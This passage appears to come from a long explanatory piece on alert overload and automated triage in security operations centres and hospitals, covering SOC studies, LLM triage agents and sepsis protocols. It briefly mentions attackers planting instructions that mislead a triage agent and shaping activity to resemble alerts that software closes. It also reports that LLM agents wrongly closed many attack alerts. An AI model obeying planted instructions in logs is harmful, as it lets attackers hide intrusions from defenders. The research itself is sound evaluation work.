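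Prophet's figures have the opposite problem. Its respondents said the average investigation takes 75 minutes. At that pace, ten analysts would get through 48 alerts a day, and a median organisation that investigated 72 of its 100 alerts would need 15 analysts. The 75 minutes may include time spent waiting for replies, or respondents may have been thinking only of serious cases.

Figures can also lose their sources when they are repeated. The SANS Institute page for its 2026 paper says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated and credits this to the SANS 2025 SOC Survey. Mathias Fuchs's abstract for the paper credits that survey only with the finding that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace, and gives no source for the other figure.

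A lower share of unopened alerts isn't necessarily good news. Two in five respondents to Prophet's 2026 survey had disabled a detection rule, or considered it, because they could not keep up with its alerts. Turning off a rule shortens the queue and lowers that share, but the activity the rule detected continues.

According to Expert Insights, 60% of the same respondents said that an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. The figure counts respondents, so it doesn't show what share of ignored alerts were dangerous. An organisation that leaves 28 alerts a day unopened leaves about 10,000 a year, and only one of them has to become a serious incident for the respondent to answer "yes". The vendors have an interest in alarming figures, and nobody outside these companies has checked them. It is reasonable to conclude that a large part of the alerts at many SOCs goes unopened,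 but the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

### Target and 3CX

Security teams sometimes fail to act on an alert even after someone has opened it. In 2013 attackers broke into the US retailer Target's network and installed malware to steal customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye some months earlier. The system detected the malware and raised a high-risk alert. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers.

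The queue cut-off can't explain this, because the alert had the right label and the first team judged it worth passing on. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alert, though that is conjecture. A more certain factor is that Target's security staff had turned off the detection system's ability to delete malicious files automatically. The researchers say this is common, since SOCs that see many false alerts don't want software to interrupt the business by mistake. With deletion off, removing the malware required a decision from Target's staff, which they did not make.

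In March 2023, attackers slipped malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses. Customers received the altered app as a normal update with a valid digital signature. Security software on their machines began to flag it about a week before the compromise became public on 29 March. Some customers asked on 3CX's forum whether the alerts were false positives, and some concluded that they were.

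That was a sensible guess. The app came from a known supplier, staff used it every day, and when many companies see the same new alert about the same program, the cause is often a faulty detection rule. It therefore looked like a false alert, as the SOC interviews use the term. But an attack through a supplier's update looks the same, because the malicious program really is the supplier's program. Analysts could tell the two apart only by checking what the app was doing, such as which outside computers it contacted. An analyst who instead marks the program as safe also keeps later alerts about it out of the queue, even if the program is malicious.

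## Alerts that software silences or closes unread

Marking a program as safe is one of several ways to remove alerts before anyone reads them. The simplest methods follow fixed rules, such as merging duplicates or silencing a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Others look for reassuring facts in the patient's history, copy analysts' past decisions, or have a language model investigate each alert and close it. These methods differ in how much information they use before removing an alert.

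### Merging duplicates

A single event can set off the same alert many times. *CT0* (2026), a study of language models trained for security work, includes a test on 1.59 million alerts from six computer environments. Grouping alerts from the same machine and the same rule within five minutes left 47,064 groups, an average of about 34 alerts each. Grouping loses little information because an analyst who opens a group can still see what happened.

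Looser grouping saves more time but is riskier. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes software that clusters similar alerts from programs monitoring individual computers. Customers of these programs may face tens of millions of alerts a day. The researchers report that the software improved the ratio of real to false alerts sixfold, which would reduce 600 false alerts for each real one to 100. They evaluated their own system, and Oliver and Batta work at Broadcom. Alerts from an attack that closely resembles everyday activity, as in the 3CX case, could be clustered with harmless ones.

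Choosing which groups to keep is harder than forming them. In the *CT0* test, analysts could review a quarter of the groups each hour. Ranking the groups by alert count kept 42.4% of the groups linked to an attack. A trained model, which was given only each alert's signature and a rough count, kept 6.0%, worse than the roughly 25% that random selection would have kept. Counting probably did well because automated scans produce many alerts, and it would do less well against an attack that triggers few.

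### Silencing windows

Hospitals silence repeat alerts so that staff don't have to check the same patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence on their Boston sepsis scores and compared three AUROC values:

- Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86. The researchers used one score for each hospitalisation, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay.
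- Per prediction, it was 0.62. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.
- Per prediction with silencing, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing. They repeated the second calculation but silenced alerts for eight hours after any score of 25 or more.

The per-patient method overstates the model's performance because it selects scores by looking back from the moment sepsis began and ignores any false alerts that the same patient set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

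Tuttle and colleagues suggest that silencing lowered the AUROC further because the silence after an early false alert blocked later useful ones. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a fast pulse, and an hour later the score reaches 27 and triggers an alert. A nurse finds nothing alarming, and the software stays silent until 17:00. The score climbs to 60 at 14:00 and the patient develops sepsis at 16:00, but no alert appears. This explanation is plausible because 13.6% of scores reached the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. A silence that starts soon after arrival therefore covers much of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

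The researchers did not test this explanation, and correct alerts may account for part of the drop. If an alert fires five hours before sepsis, the silent hours that follow may count as misses, even though a nurse already knows about the patient. The simulation also silenced the software after every alert. Hospitals often silence it only after a clinician judges the alert false, which should hide fewer patients who are already getting worse.

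The study is also a preprint that covers only three hospitals for 11 weeks in 2024, and it used the standard version of the model instead of one tuned to local patients. Other validations it cites found higher AUROCs per prediction, between 0.75 and 0.85 at the four health systems described earlier and 0.84 for a locally trained version. The study excluded 119 patients who received their first score only when sepsis began. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity from 62% to 56%.

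The harm may therefore be larger or smaller elsewhere, but the problem isn't specific to Epic's model. Any fixed period of silence after a false alert can hide a real deterioration during that period. A hospital could lift the silence when the score rises well above the level that set off the first alert, though this study did not test this.

### Rules drawn from the patient's history

Instead of silencing alerts for a set period, a rule can check the patient's record for evidence that an alert is unnecessary. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined drug allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. In 2023, prescribers there received 101,492 of these alerts, concerning 9,111 patients, and overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's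 allergy list. The others were for a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52%, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that a rule based on these earlier doses could safely remove between 52% and 70% of the alerts. Removing 52% would reduce the average patient's alerts from 11 to about five.

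The researchers assumed, without confirming it, that patients had tolerated the earlier doses. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in a patient who has taken them safely before. Other patients may have received the drug under a desensitisation protocol, which builds up tolerance under supervision. Masud and colleagues propose excluding risky drugs from such a rule. Alternatively, the software could show the earlier doses in a notice that doesn't interrupt the order, so the prescriber still decides. They add that hospitals hesitate to switch off even ineffective alerts for fear of legal liability.

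Patients' records were a better guide to these alerts than prescribers' responses. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They overrode 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Software trained to predict these responses could reach 98.9% accuracy by suppressing every alert. Masud and colleagues warn that machine learning that relies on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions.

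### Learning from analysts' decisions

Security companies do train software on such responses. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system at Sophos, a security company whose analysts monitor its customers' networks. Its central assumption is that analysts will treat an alert as they treated similar ones. It handles each alert in four steps:

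1. The software assigns the alert to one of about 4,000 categories.
2. It calculates how often analysts investigated alerts in that category, and alerts about the same user or machine, over the past day, week and month. For categories, it does this both for the one customer and for all customers together.
3. A classifier combines these rates with other facts, such as how long ago the category last appeared, into a score.
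4. If the score is below a threshold, the software closes the alert. The others go to analysts in order of score, and the analysts' decisions update the rates.

This lets the system react quickly. If analysts investigate a stolen account, later alerts about the same account will score higher without retraining. New kinds of alert are harder to score, because the software gives a category with no history an investigation rate of zero, the same rate as a category whose alerts analysts always dismiss. The classifier has to tell the two apart from the other facts, such as the number of past alerts.

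The labels come from analysts' actions. An alert that an analyst doesn't add to an investigation is immediately labeled "benign". The training and test data covered six months and 1.2 million alerts, of which analysts had investigated 13.5%.

Sophos then ran the system live for six months on about 3.1 million alerts. It closed 61% of them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%, which usually means the share of alerts needing investigation that the software wrongly closed. If alerts needing investigation were as common as in the earlier data, the software wrongly closed about 5,700 of them, or roughly 31 a day across all customers. The number of missed attacks may be lower, because an investigation at Sophos contained about five alerts on average, and analysts could have found the same attack through another alert.

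*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a stricter approach, tried at a large company's SOC. A language model triages alerts by following written instructions, which the software rewrites after comparing the model's decisions with those of analysts. A version of the instructions passes only if the model, following it, closes none of the threats in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version passes, every alert goes to a person.

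The researchers then tested the instructions on later alerts of four kinds, 150 of each. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last column is calculated from the reported accuracy.

| Kind of alert | Threats among 150 alerts | Threats passed to a person | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious program activity | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Possible password theft | 19 | 100% | 47% |
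| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The condition held on later alerts for three of the four kinds, although one of those kinds included only five threats. For the fourth, suspicious program activity, the model closed about 12 of the 60 threats. Two other methods of improving instructions, which lacked the strict condition, did worse on this kind and escalated only 49% and 58% of the threats.

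Caution also limited the time saved, because analysts would still have received about 120 of the 150 phishing alerts. For password theft, the model closed about 90% of harmless alerts in the earlier set but only 47% in the later one. Analysts' past decisions go out of date as a company changes its software, and most of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the earlier data, such as newly installed security tools.

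### Agents that investigate before closing

A classifier can only use the facts its designers chose to give it. A language-model agent can search the logs for more, much as a first-line analyst would, and then close the alert or pass it on.

The agents in *CORTEX* divide this work. One classifies the alert, others collect evidence, and another writes the verdict. If any part of the investigation points to a threat, the alert goes to a person. The researchers tested the system on investigations from more than ten scenarios in real SOCs. For alerts that needed action, its F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. The false-positive rate was also lower than the single agent's, at 14.2% compared with 24.9%, but the median time per alert was longer, at 152 seconds compared with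 45.

The reported results do not include sensitivity, which matters most when software closes alerts. With an F1 of 0.78, the system could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of the real threats, depending on what share of the alerts it escalated were real. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company, and they acknowledge that missing context or instructions planted by an attacker could mislead the system.

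Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues did measure missed attacks in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They replayed four days of recorded activity, including an attack, through a working SIEM, which produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. They tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with five common ways of organising an investigation, and all five closed at least 40% of the attack alerts. The table shows three of them, along with AIDA, a system the researchers then designed. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

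| Method | How it works | Attack alerts closed | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Runs a few searches, then decides | 91 (40%) | 5,075 |
| Majority vote | Investigates three times and takes the majority decision | 122 (54%) | 28,002 |
| Self-checking | Writes and answers questions about its own decision | 158 (70%) | 33,438 |
| AIDA | Uses separate agents to investigate, challenge and judge | 7 (3%) | 33,942 |

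Records of the 6,235 investigations show where the five common methods went wrong:

- They treated an empty search as reassurance. An agent that chose each search in light of the last one closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.
- They made decisions worse by reviewing them. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions during self-review but spoiled 79 correct ones. The self-checking method in the table corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
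- They did not look harder before closing an alert, even though closing it ends the investigation. Four of the five had found fewer records before closing an alert than before passing one on.

AIDA's rules are meant to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a decision. A second agent challenges that decision without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. AIDA closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity is harmless or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing it. It passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods.

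The debate between agents may matter less than the table suggests. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, AIDA's first agent alone reached an F1 of 0.917 and the full system 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from how the first agent collects and records evidence. The choice of model matters too. With the same rules, F1 was 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B and 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models.

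The test was also easier than a real queue in some ways. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of noisy automated scanning. AIDA caught nearly all of these but missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker tried to gain administrator rights. Attack alerts made up 18% of the total, far more than the 0.01% at the Illinois supercomputing centre. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and AIDA made errors at the same rates, only about one in 13 of the alerts it passed on would come from an attack.

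Newer models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 135 alert-triage tasks and 25 longer investigations. Recent models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 clearly outperformed earlier ones, especially on the complex tasks, but the researchers still saw much room for improvement.

### When hurried dismissals become labels

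Software trained on analysts' decisions can learn their mistakes. An analyst who closes an alert after ten seconds may produce the same "benign" label as one who spends an hour ruling out an attack. If the hasty label is wrong, the model learns to close similar alerts, and the usual accuracy figures don't show the error because they are calculated from the same labels.

Suppose 100 alerts belong to real attacks, and hurried analysts recognise 80 of them and dismiss 20. A model trained on their decisions closes the same 20 and, at AACT's error rate of 1.36%, about one of the other 80. That rate counts only the threats the analysts recognised, so in this example the model misses about 21% of the alerts from real attacks. There is no published figure for how many attacks the Sophos analysts missed, so AACT's real rate could be close to 1.36% or well above it.

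Some analyst mistakes don't pass into the model, because it in effect averages out random errors. If analysts wrongly dismiss a certain kind of alert half the time, for no consistent reason, the records still show that they investigate the other half. AACT would give such alerts a high investigation rate and send them to a person, including some that an individual analyst would have dismissed.

The model learns habits that analysts share. When every analyst assumes that alerts from a noisy tool are false, the investigation rate for that tool falls to nearly zero, and an alert from a real attack looks like all the others. Alert fatigue tends to produce these shared errors, because people learn to dismiss particular alerts on sight.

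Automatic closing then removes the evidence that could correct the habit. Analysts make no decisions about alerts they never see, so their records won't show when a harmless kind of alert becomes dangerous. If the software's closures count as dismissals, the investigation rate falls further and the model trains on its own output.

Chen and colleagues propose that people check a sample of the closed alerts and rewrite the instructions as soon as one turns out to be a threat, but they did not test this. They also treat analysts' disagreements as differences in local standards, so a model can fully meet their condition and still repeat a mistake that the whole team makes.

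Labels that don't depend on analysts avoid the problem. Tsegai and colleagues knew which alerts belonged to the attack because the recorded data came with notes on what the attacker had done. Real networks don't come with such notes, although investigators can recover some of them after a break-in. A hospital can check whether a patient later developed sepsis or reacted to a drug, but this takes more work than counting clicks and only helps if the hospital includes patients whose alerts it silenced.

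### When closing alerts is safer than leaving them

Software that wrongly closes some real alerts can still be an improvement if people weren't going to read them. In the SOC from the last section, ten analysts open 360 of 3,000 alerts a day. If they pick without knowing which alerts are real, they reach 12% of the attacks. Suppose software closes 61% of the alerts and loses 1.36% of the attacks. The analysts can then open 360 of the remaining 1,170 alerts, or 31%, and reach about 30% of the attacks, more than twice as many as before.

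If analysts pick alerts at random and can't finish the queue with or without the software, the software helps when it removes a smaller share of the attacks than of the alerts. Each of the tests above can be assessed on this measure, but they can't be ranked against each other because they used different data.

| System | Alerts or groups removed | Attack alerts or groups lost | Better than random removal? |
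|---|---|---|---|
| AACT | 61% | 1.36%, judged by analysts' labels | Yes |
| AIDA | 82% | 3% | Yes |
| Single-pass agent | At least 86% | 40% | Yes |
| *CT0* model | 74% | 94% | No |

An agent that misses 40% of attack alerts still catches more of them than a team that opens one alert in eight at random. The same agent would be much worse than a team that could examine every alert. Whether to hand over the work therefore depends on how much of the queue people now read properly, which many organisations don't measure.

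Analysts don't pick entirely at random, however. Someone who knows the network may already put the most suspicious alerts first, which raises the standard the software has to meet. Attackers who learn which alerts the software closes can also try to make their activity resemble those alerts, and Chen and colleagues explicitly leave such attacks out of their tests. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening security alerts and found that only a small number had tested a system in production or in the field.

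An organisation that openly lets software close some of its alerts can at least name the person who set the threshold, publish an estimate of the threats missed and tell customers which alerts no person will read. Analysts who don't finish their queue also miss threats, but nobody chose how many or has to defend the number. By the same standard, a hospital that silences sepsis alerts for eight hours should be able to say how many patients deteriorate in that time.

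Tsegai and colleagues describe AIDA as a tool to support analysts and recommend human review for high-impact decisions. Yet in their test it closed 82% of the alerts without an analyst, including one for an attempt to gain administrator rights. Someone has to identify the high-impact decisions before a person can review them, and when the software closes an alert, it has already made that judgement.

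## Alerts that staff are required to act on

A hospital can also hand a decision to a score by requiring staff to act whenever the score raises an alert. There is a good reason for this, since an alert helps only if someone acts on it. In a randomised trial covering 10,422 visits, a display showed staff on an 85-bed cardiac ward how each patient's risk score was changing, but they were not required to respond. The display made no difference to the main outcome, a combination of deaths and emergencies such as cardiac arrest.

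How much freedom staff lose depends on what they are required to do. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert at Stanford Hospital that uses the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI). The EDI combines 31 measures from a patient's record to predict whether the patient will need emergency help, move to intensive care or die. When the score reaches 65, an alert instructs the nurse and the physician to hold a huddle, a short meeting about one patient, and work through a checklist. At that threshold, a local validation study had found a PPV and a sensitivity of 20%, so about four in five alerts would be false. A false alert leads to an unnecessary huddle, but if the same alert required staff to give a drug, about four in five of the patients who received it would not have needed it.

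| What the rule requires | What the score settles | What staff still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Software pages an emergency team | Which patients the team hears about, and when | Whether the patient needs treatment or intensive care |
| Nurse and physician hold a huddle | That they discuss the patient | What to change, if anything |
| Nurse starts a set treatment | The first treatment | Whether to object |
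| Nurse starts a set treatment unless a physician approves an exception | The first treatment, unless a physician agrees in time | Whether to ask |

Rules also affect how much work it takes to disagree with an alert. A nurse can start the protocol and move on, but if she refuses, she may have to find a physician, write down her reasons and later explain herself to a manager. Even if she is allowed to refuse, she will have to be quite sure she is right to do all that while other patients are waiting.

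Measuring compliance adds to the pressure. Suppose a hospital requires fluids for every patient flagged for sepsis and reports the share who received them within an hour. If 13 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, a nurse who gives fluids to all 100 has a compliance rate of 100%, while one who examines everyone and correctly treats only the 13 has a rate of 13%. The hospital could count a written reason for withholding fluids as compliance, but then the figure would have the same weakness as the override reasons for medication alerts.

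### Nurses' accounts of sepsis protocols

Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years, was helping out in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American, the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to begin intravenous fluids. The protocol called for a large dose immediately, according to *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a March 2025 Associated Press article carried by IBJ.

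When Hart examined the woman, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not have cleared the extra fluid, which might have collected in her lungs. The charge nurse still pressed him to follow the protocol. Hart refused, and a physician instead treated the woman with dopamine, which raises blood pressure. The hospital later said its AI tools support clinicians' judgement and do not replace it.

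The flag may have been correct, since a patient with failed kidneys can also have sepsis, and low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the flag. A hospital that judged the alert only by its PPV could count this case as a success, even if the fluids had harmed the patient.

By the fixed-score test, a person decided this case, because a patient with the same flag and healthy kidneys would presumably have received the fluids and this patient did not. But that required a nurse willing to refuse an instruction and a physician close enough to step in. In its reply, the hospital described how staff should use the software, but by Hart's account the charge nurse treated the flag as an order.

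Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, she was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not account for the patient's leukaemia. Leukaemia can push the white blood cell count far outside the normal range, and many sepsis criteria treat an abnormal count as a sign of infection. Beebe said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients unless a physician approved an override.

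Requiring nurses to get approval before overriding a sepsis score can be defended because sepsis can kill within hours, and wrongly withholding treatment may do more harm than starting it unnecessarily. A second opinion catches some of those mistakes. But nurses don't need approval to follow the score, so they can act on a wrong alert without anyone reviewing it.

Nurses' unions argue that these cases are part of a wider pattern. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the US, told the Senate that AI was "limiting the use of nurses' professional judgment" and putting patients and nurses at risk, according to 404 Media. Nurses also protested outside Kaiser Permanente, a large health system whose Advance Alert software analyses patients' data every hour. By Kaiser's own estimate, the system saves 500 lives a year, but a system can save lives overall and still push some nurses into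 acting against their judgement. Unlike the Nevada protocol, Kaiser's system has specially assigned nurses review the records before they contact the hospital's team.

An opinion piece in American Nurse cites a survey of 2,300 nurses by the largest nurses' union. Among nurses who work where AI heavily directs care, 69% said the algorithm routinely contradicts what they know is right, and most said they could not override it. The piece doesn't give the size of this group, and the union campaigns on the issue. The survey does not show who was right when nurses and software disagreed.

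### Whether nurses feel safe overriding

A more recent poll asked about the consequences of disagreeing. Black Book Research, a market-research company, polled 202 US nurses in August 2026, and TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports the results:

- 38% said that they felt safe overriding AI.
- 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions.
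- 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.
- 51% said that their hospital used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching.
- 56% said that managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

The 38% represents about 77 people. If the nurses were a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between 31% and 45%, but market-research polls seldom use random samples, and nurses with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to answer. The poll also covered many kinds of AI, and only 66% of the nurses used predictive risk alerts. Others may have been thinking of staffing software or automatic note-taking. "Safe" could also mean safe for the patient or for the nurse's job. A nurse who doubts her own judgement about a patient would give the same answer as one who fears her manager, but changing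 the hospital's rules could fix only the manager's behaviour.

The answers about documentation and managers are more specific, and they agree with what Hart and Beebe described. They also suggest how pressure can distort the record. Of the nurses, 52% had changed the timing of documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. Scores such as the EDI use vital signs and nursing assessments, so if nurses change when they enter these, the scores change too. A third of the nurses were less willing to report a near miss, which is one way a hospital could learn that its protocol was causing harm.

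### A required huddle for children with suspected sepsis

A hospital can require a quick response to an alert without dictating the treatment. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluated one such system at two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, a pop-up alerted the nurse, and clinicians called a sepsis huddle. The study compared 268,102 visits before the system went live with 331,061 visits afterwards, all between January 2021 and April 2024.

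The model predicted sepsis less accurately than its vendor had reported. The researchers judged it by the alerts clinicians received, accounting for the threshold in use and when each alert appeared. They also pointed to differences between hospitals in workflow, documentation and patients.

About three in every 1,000 visits to these departments involved sepsis, so even a fairly accurate model would trigger many unnecessary huddles. If a model caught 60% of the cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other children, staff would hold about 52 huddles per 1,000 visits, and two of them would be for a child with sepsis. A huddle does a healthy child no direct harm, but it takes several people away from other patients.

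Care did get somewhat faster after the system went live.

| Among children with sepsis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Average time to first fluids | – | 16.7 minutes sooner |
| Died within 30 days | 45 of 741 (6.1%) | 52 of 1,114 (4.7%) |
| Moved from the emergency department to intensive care | 87% | 84% |
| Days free of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

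The improvement in time to fluids was statistically significant, and the improvement in time to antibiotics was borderline. The changes in deaths and intensive care could all be due to chance, including the drop in days free of intensive care, which would be a worse outcome.

The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose by about a fifth, from 0.28% to 0.34%. Huddles may have led staff to recognise milder cases they would previously have missed. That would benefit those children, but adding milder cases to the group would also lower its death rate even if no more of them survived. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate this effect from a real improvement in survival, or either of them from changes in the infections circulating after the pandemic began.

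### The RWJBarnabas study

The best evidence for an automatic response comes from a larger study of adults, published in NEJM AI in 2026 by researchers at Rutgers University and RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group. It examined 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that had started using the EDI to page their rapid response teams, the critical care specialists who go to patients on ordinary wards whose condition is getting worse.

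*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and labels it green below 30, yellow from 30 to 59 and red at 60 or above. When a patient turns red, the software sends a notice to the phones of the rapid response team on duty. It sends nothing if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has set off a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

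After the hospitals introduced the system, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026). Someone activated the team during 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

The fall of 4.5 percentage points means one fewer death for every 22 high-risk patients. After adjusting for differences in risk between the two groups, the researchers put the reduction in the odds of death at 18%. The raw figures give a 24% reduction in the odds, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. Pennic describes the result as an 18% reduction in mortality, but odds and death rates are different measures. Starting from a death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds would bring the rate to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 patients, which would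 still be a large benefit.

### How much the alerts contributed

The study compared patients before and after the change, so other changes over that time, such as new staff, new treatments or a different mix of illnesses, could have contributed to the fall in deaths. If care was improving everywhere, deaths should also have fallen among patients for whom the software sent no page. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement gives death rates only for the high-risk group, so readers can't use it to check this.

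The Stanford researchers tested the effect of the alert more directly by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. Patients who score 59 and 61 are about equally ill and benefit equally from any general improvement in care, but only a score of 61 triggers a page.

The extra team visits also seem too few to explain the whole result. For every 100 high-risk patients, about 12 more stays included a visit and between three and five fewer patients died. If the extra visits were the only cause, roughly a quarter to a third of them would have had to save a life, which is hard to believe. Part of the benefit may have come from the team reaching other patients sooner, including the 25% it would have seen anyway. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notices. The study can't show how much each contributed,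 so a hospital that copied only the paging system might see a smaller effect.

Nurses may also have taken vital signs more often once they knew that the score mattered. If so, more patients might have briefly passed 60 and counted as high-risk, including some who were never in much danger. Including those patients would lower the group's death rate. More patients may also have moved to a hospice to die, which would reduce deaths in hospital without anyone living longer. RWJBarnabas Health didn't address either possibility in its announcement.

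The people reporting the result had an interest in it. The lead author is the health system's vice-president of health informatics. Six months into the rollout, RWJBarnabas was already reporting a 15% relative reduction in inpatient mortality, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Its partners at Rutgers included researchers from the School of Public Health.

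An earlier British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), had similar results. It examined software that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas of a district hospital to a rapid response team. Notices to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135, possibly because the team's visits also prompted decisions about how far to treat. Like the New Jersey study, this one is weakened by its before-and-after comparison.

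### What the score decided at RWJBarnabas

The score determined which patients the software alerted the team about, and when, but the team chose the treatment. If two patients both score 61, the team receives the same notice for both, but it can give one fluids, move the other to intensive care or leave either where they are. Transfers did not rise significantly, which suggests that the team didn't treat a page as a reason to move a patient. The health system's guidelines say that AI tools should add to physicians' assessments, not replace them, and the design of the workflow made that possible. O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

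The team was not activated in 62.5% of high-risk stays even after the change. Some of these patients were already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, so the software sent no page. In other cases, the ward's own doctors may have had the problem under control. RWJBarnabas Health doesn't report how often the team received a page and decided not to go. That figure would be the clearest sign of whether the team's members were using their judgement or had begun to ignore the pages.

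Accuracy is also harder to measure once a score pages the team. The EDI predicts a combination of events that includes a call to the rapid response team. If the software pages the team and the team comes, the prediction counts as correct, even if the patient would have been fine. A hospital that checks the score's PPV after introducing the alerts therefore needs to exclude calls the alerts caused.

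Patients who score below the threshold of 60 still get no automatic help. A patient whose score climbs from 20 to 55 in an afternoon doesn't trigger a page, while one who stays at 61 does. RWJBarnabas is now working on alerts for scores that rise quickly. For patients below 60, someone on the ward has to notice the problem and call the team, and a nurse who is used to the team coming without a call may be slower to make one. The experiments on reliance make that a reasonable concern, though neither hospital study measured it.

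## When human review no longer changes the outcome

Even where no protocol requires staff to follow a triage score, their review may never change an outcome, because a quick look rarely turns up evidence strong enough to outweigh the score. Bayes' theorem, which gave the share of alerts that are real, also shows how strong that evidence must be.

### What a quick look can change

The calculation is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A 13% chance of sepsis means odds of 13 to 87, or about 0.15 to 1. A review changes the odds like this:

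Odds after review = odds implied by the score × weight of the evidence found

The weight of a finding is how many times as common it is in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. Suppose, for illustration, that two-thirds of flagged patients with sepsis look unwell from the door of the room, and one-third of flagged patients without sepsis do too. Looking unwell then has a weight of 2. Looking well has a weight of one-half, because one-third of the patients with sepsis look well, compared with two-thirds of those without it.

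A nurse also needs an action level, the chance of sepsis above which she will act. The table compares a nurse who acts above 50% with one who acts above 10%.

| Chance implied by the score | What the nurse sees | Chance after looking | Action level of 50% | Action level of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | Patient looks unwell | 23% | Dismiss | Act |
| 13% | Patient looks well | 7% | Dismiss | Dismiss |
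| 80% | Patient looks unwell | 89% | Act | Act |
| 80% | Patient looks well | 67% | Act | Act |

With an action level of 50%, the nurse dismisses every alert at 13% and acts on every alert at 80%, because nothing she sees is strong enough evidence to change either decision. Acting on an alert at 13% would take evidence of about 6.7 to 1 for sepsis (87 divided by 13), and dismissing one at 80% would take evidence of more than 4 to 1 against it. By the fixed-score test this is de facto delegation, although the nurse looks at every patient and reasons correctly.

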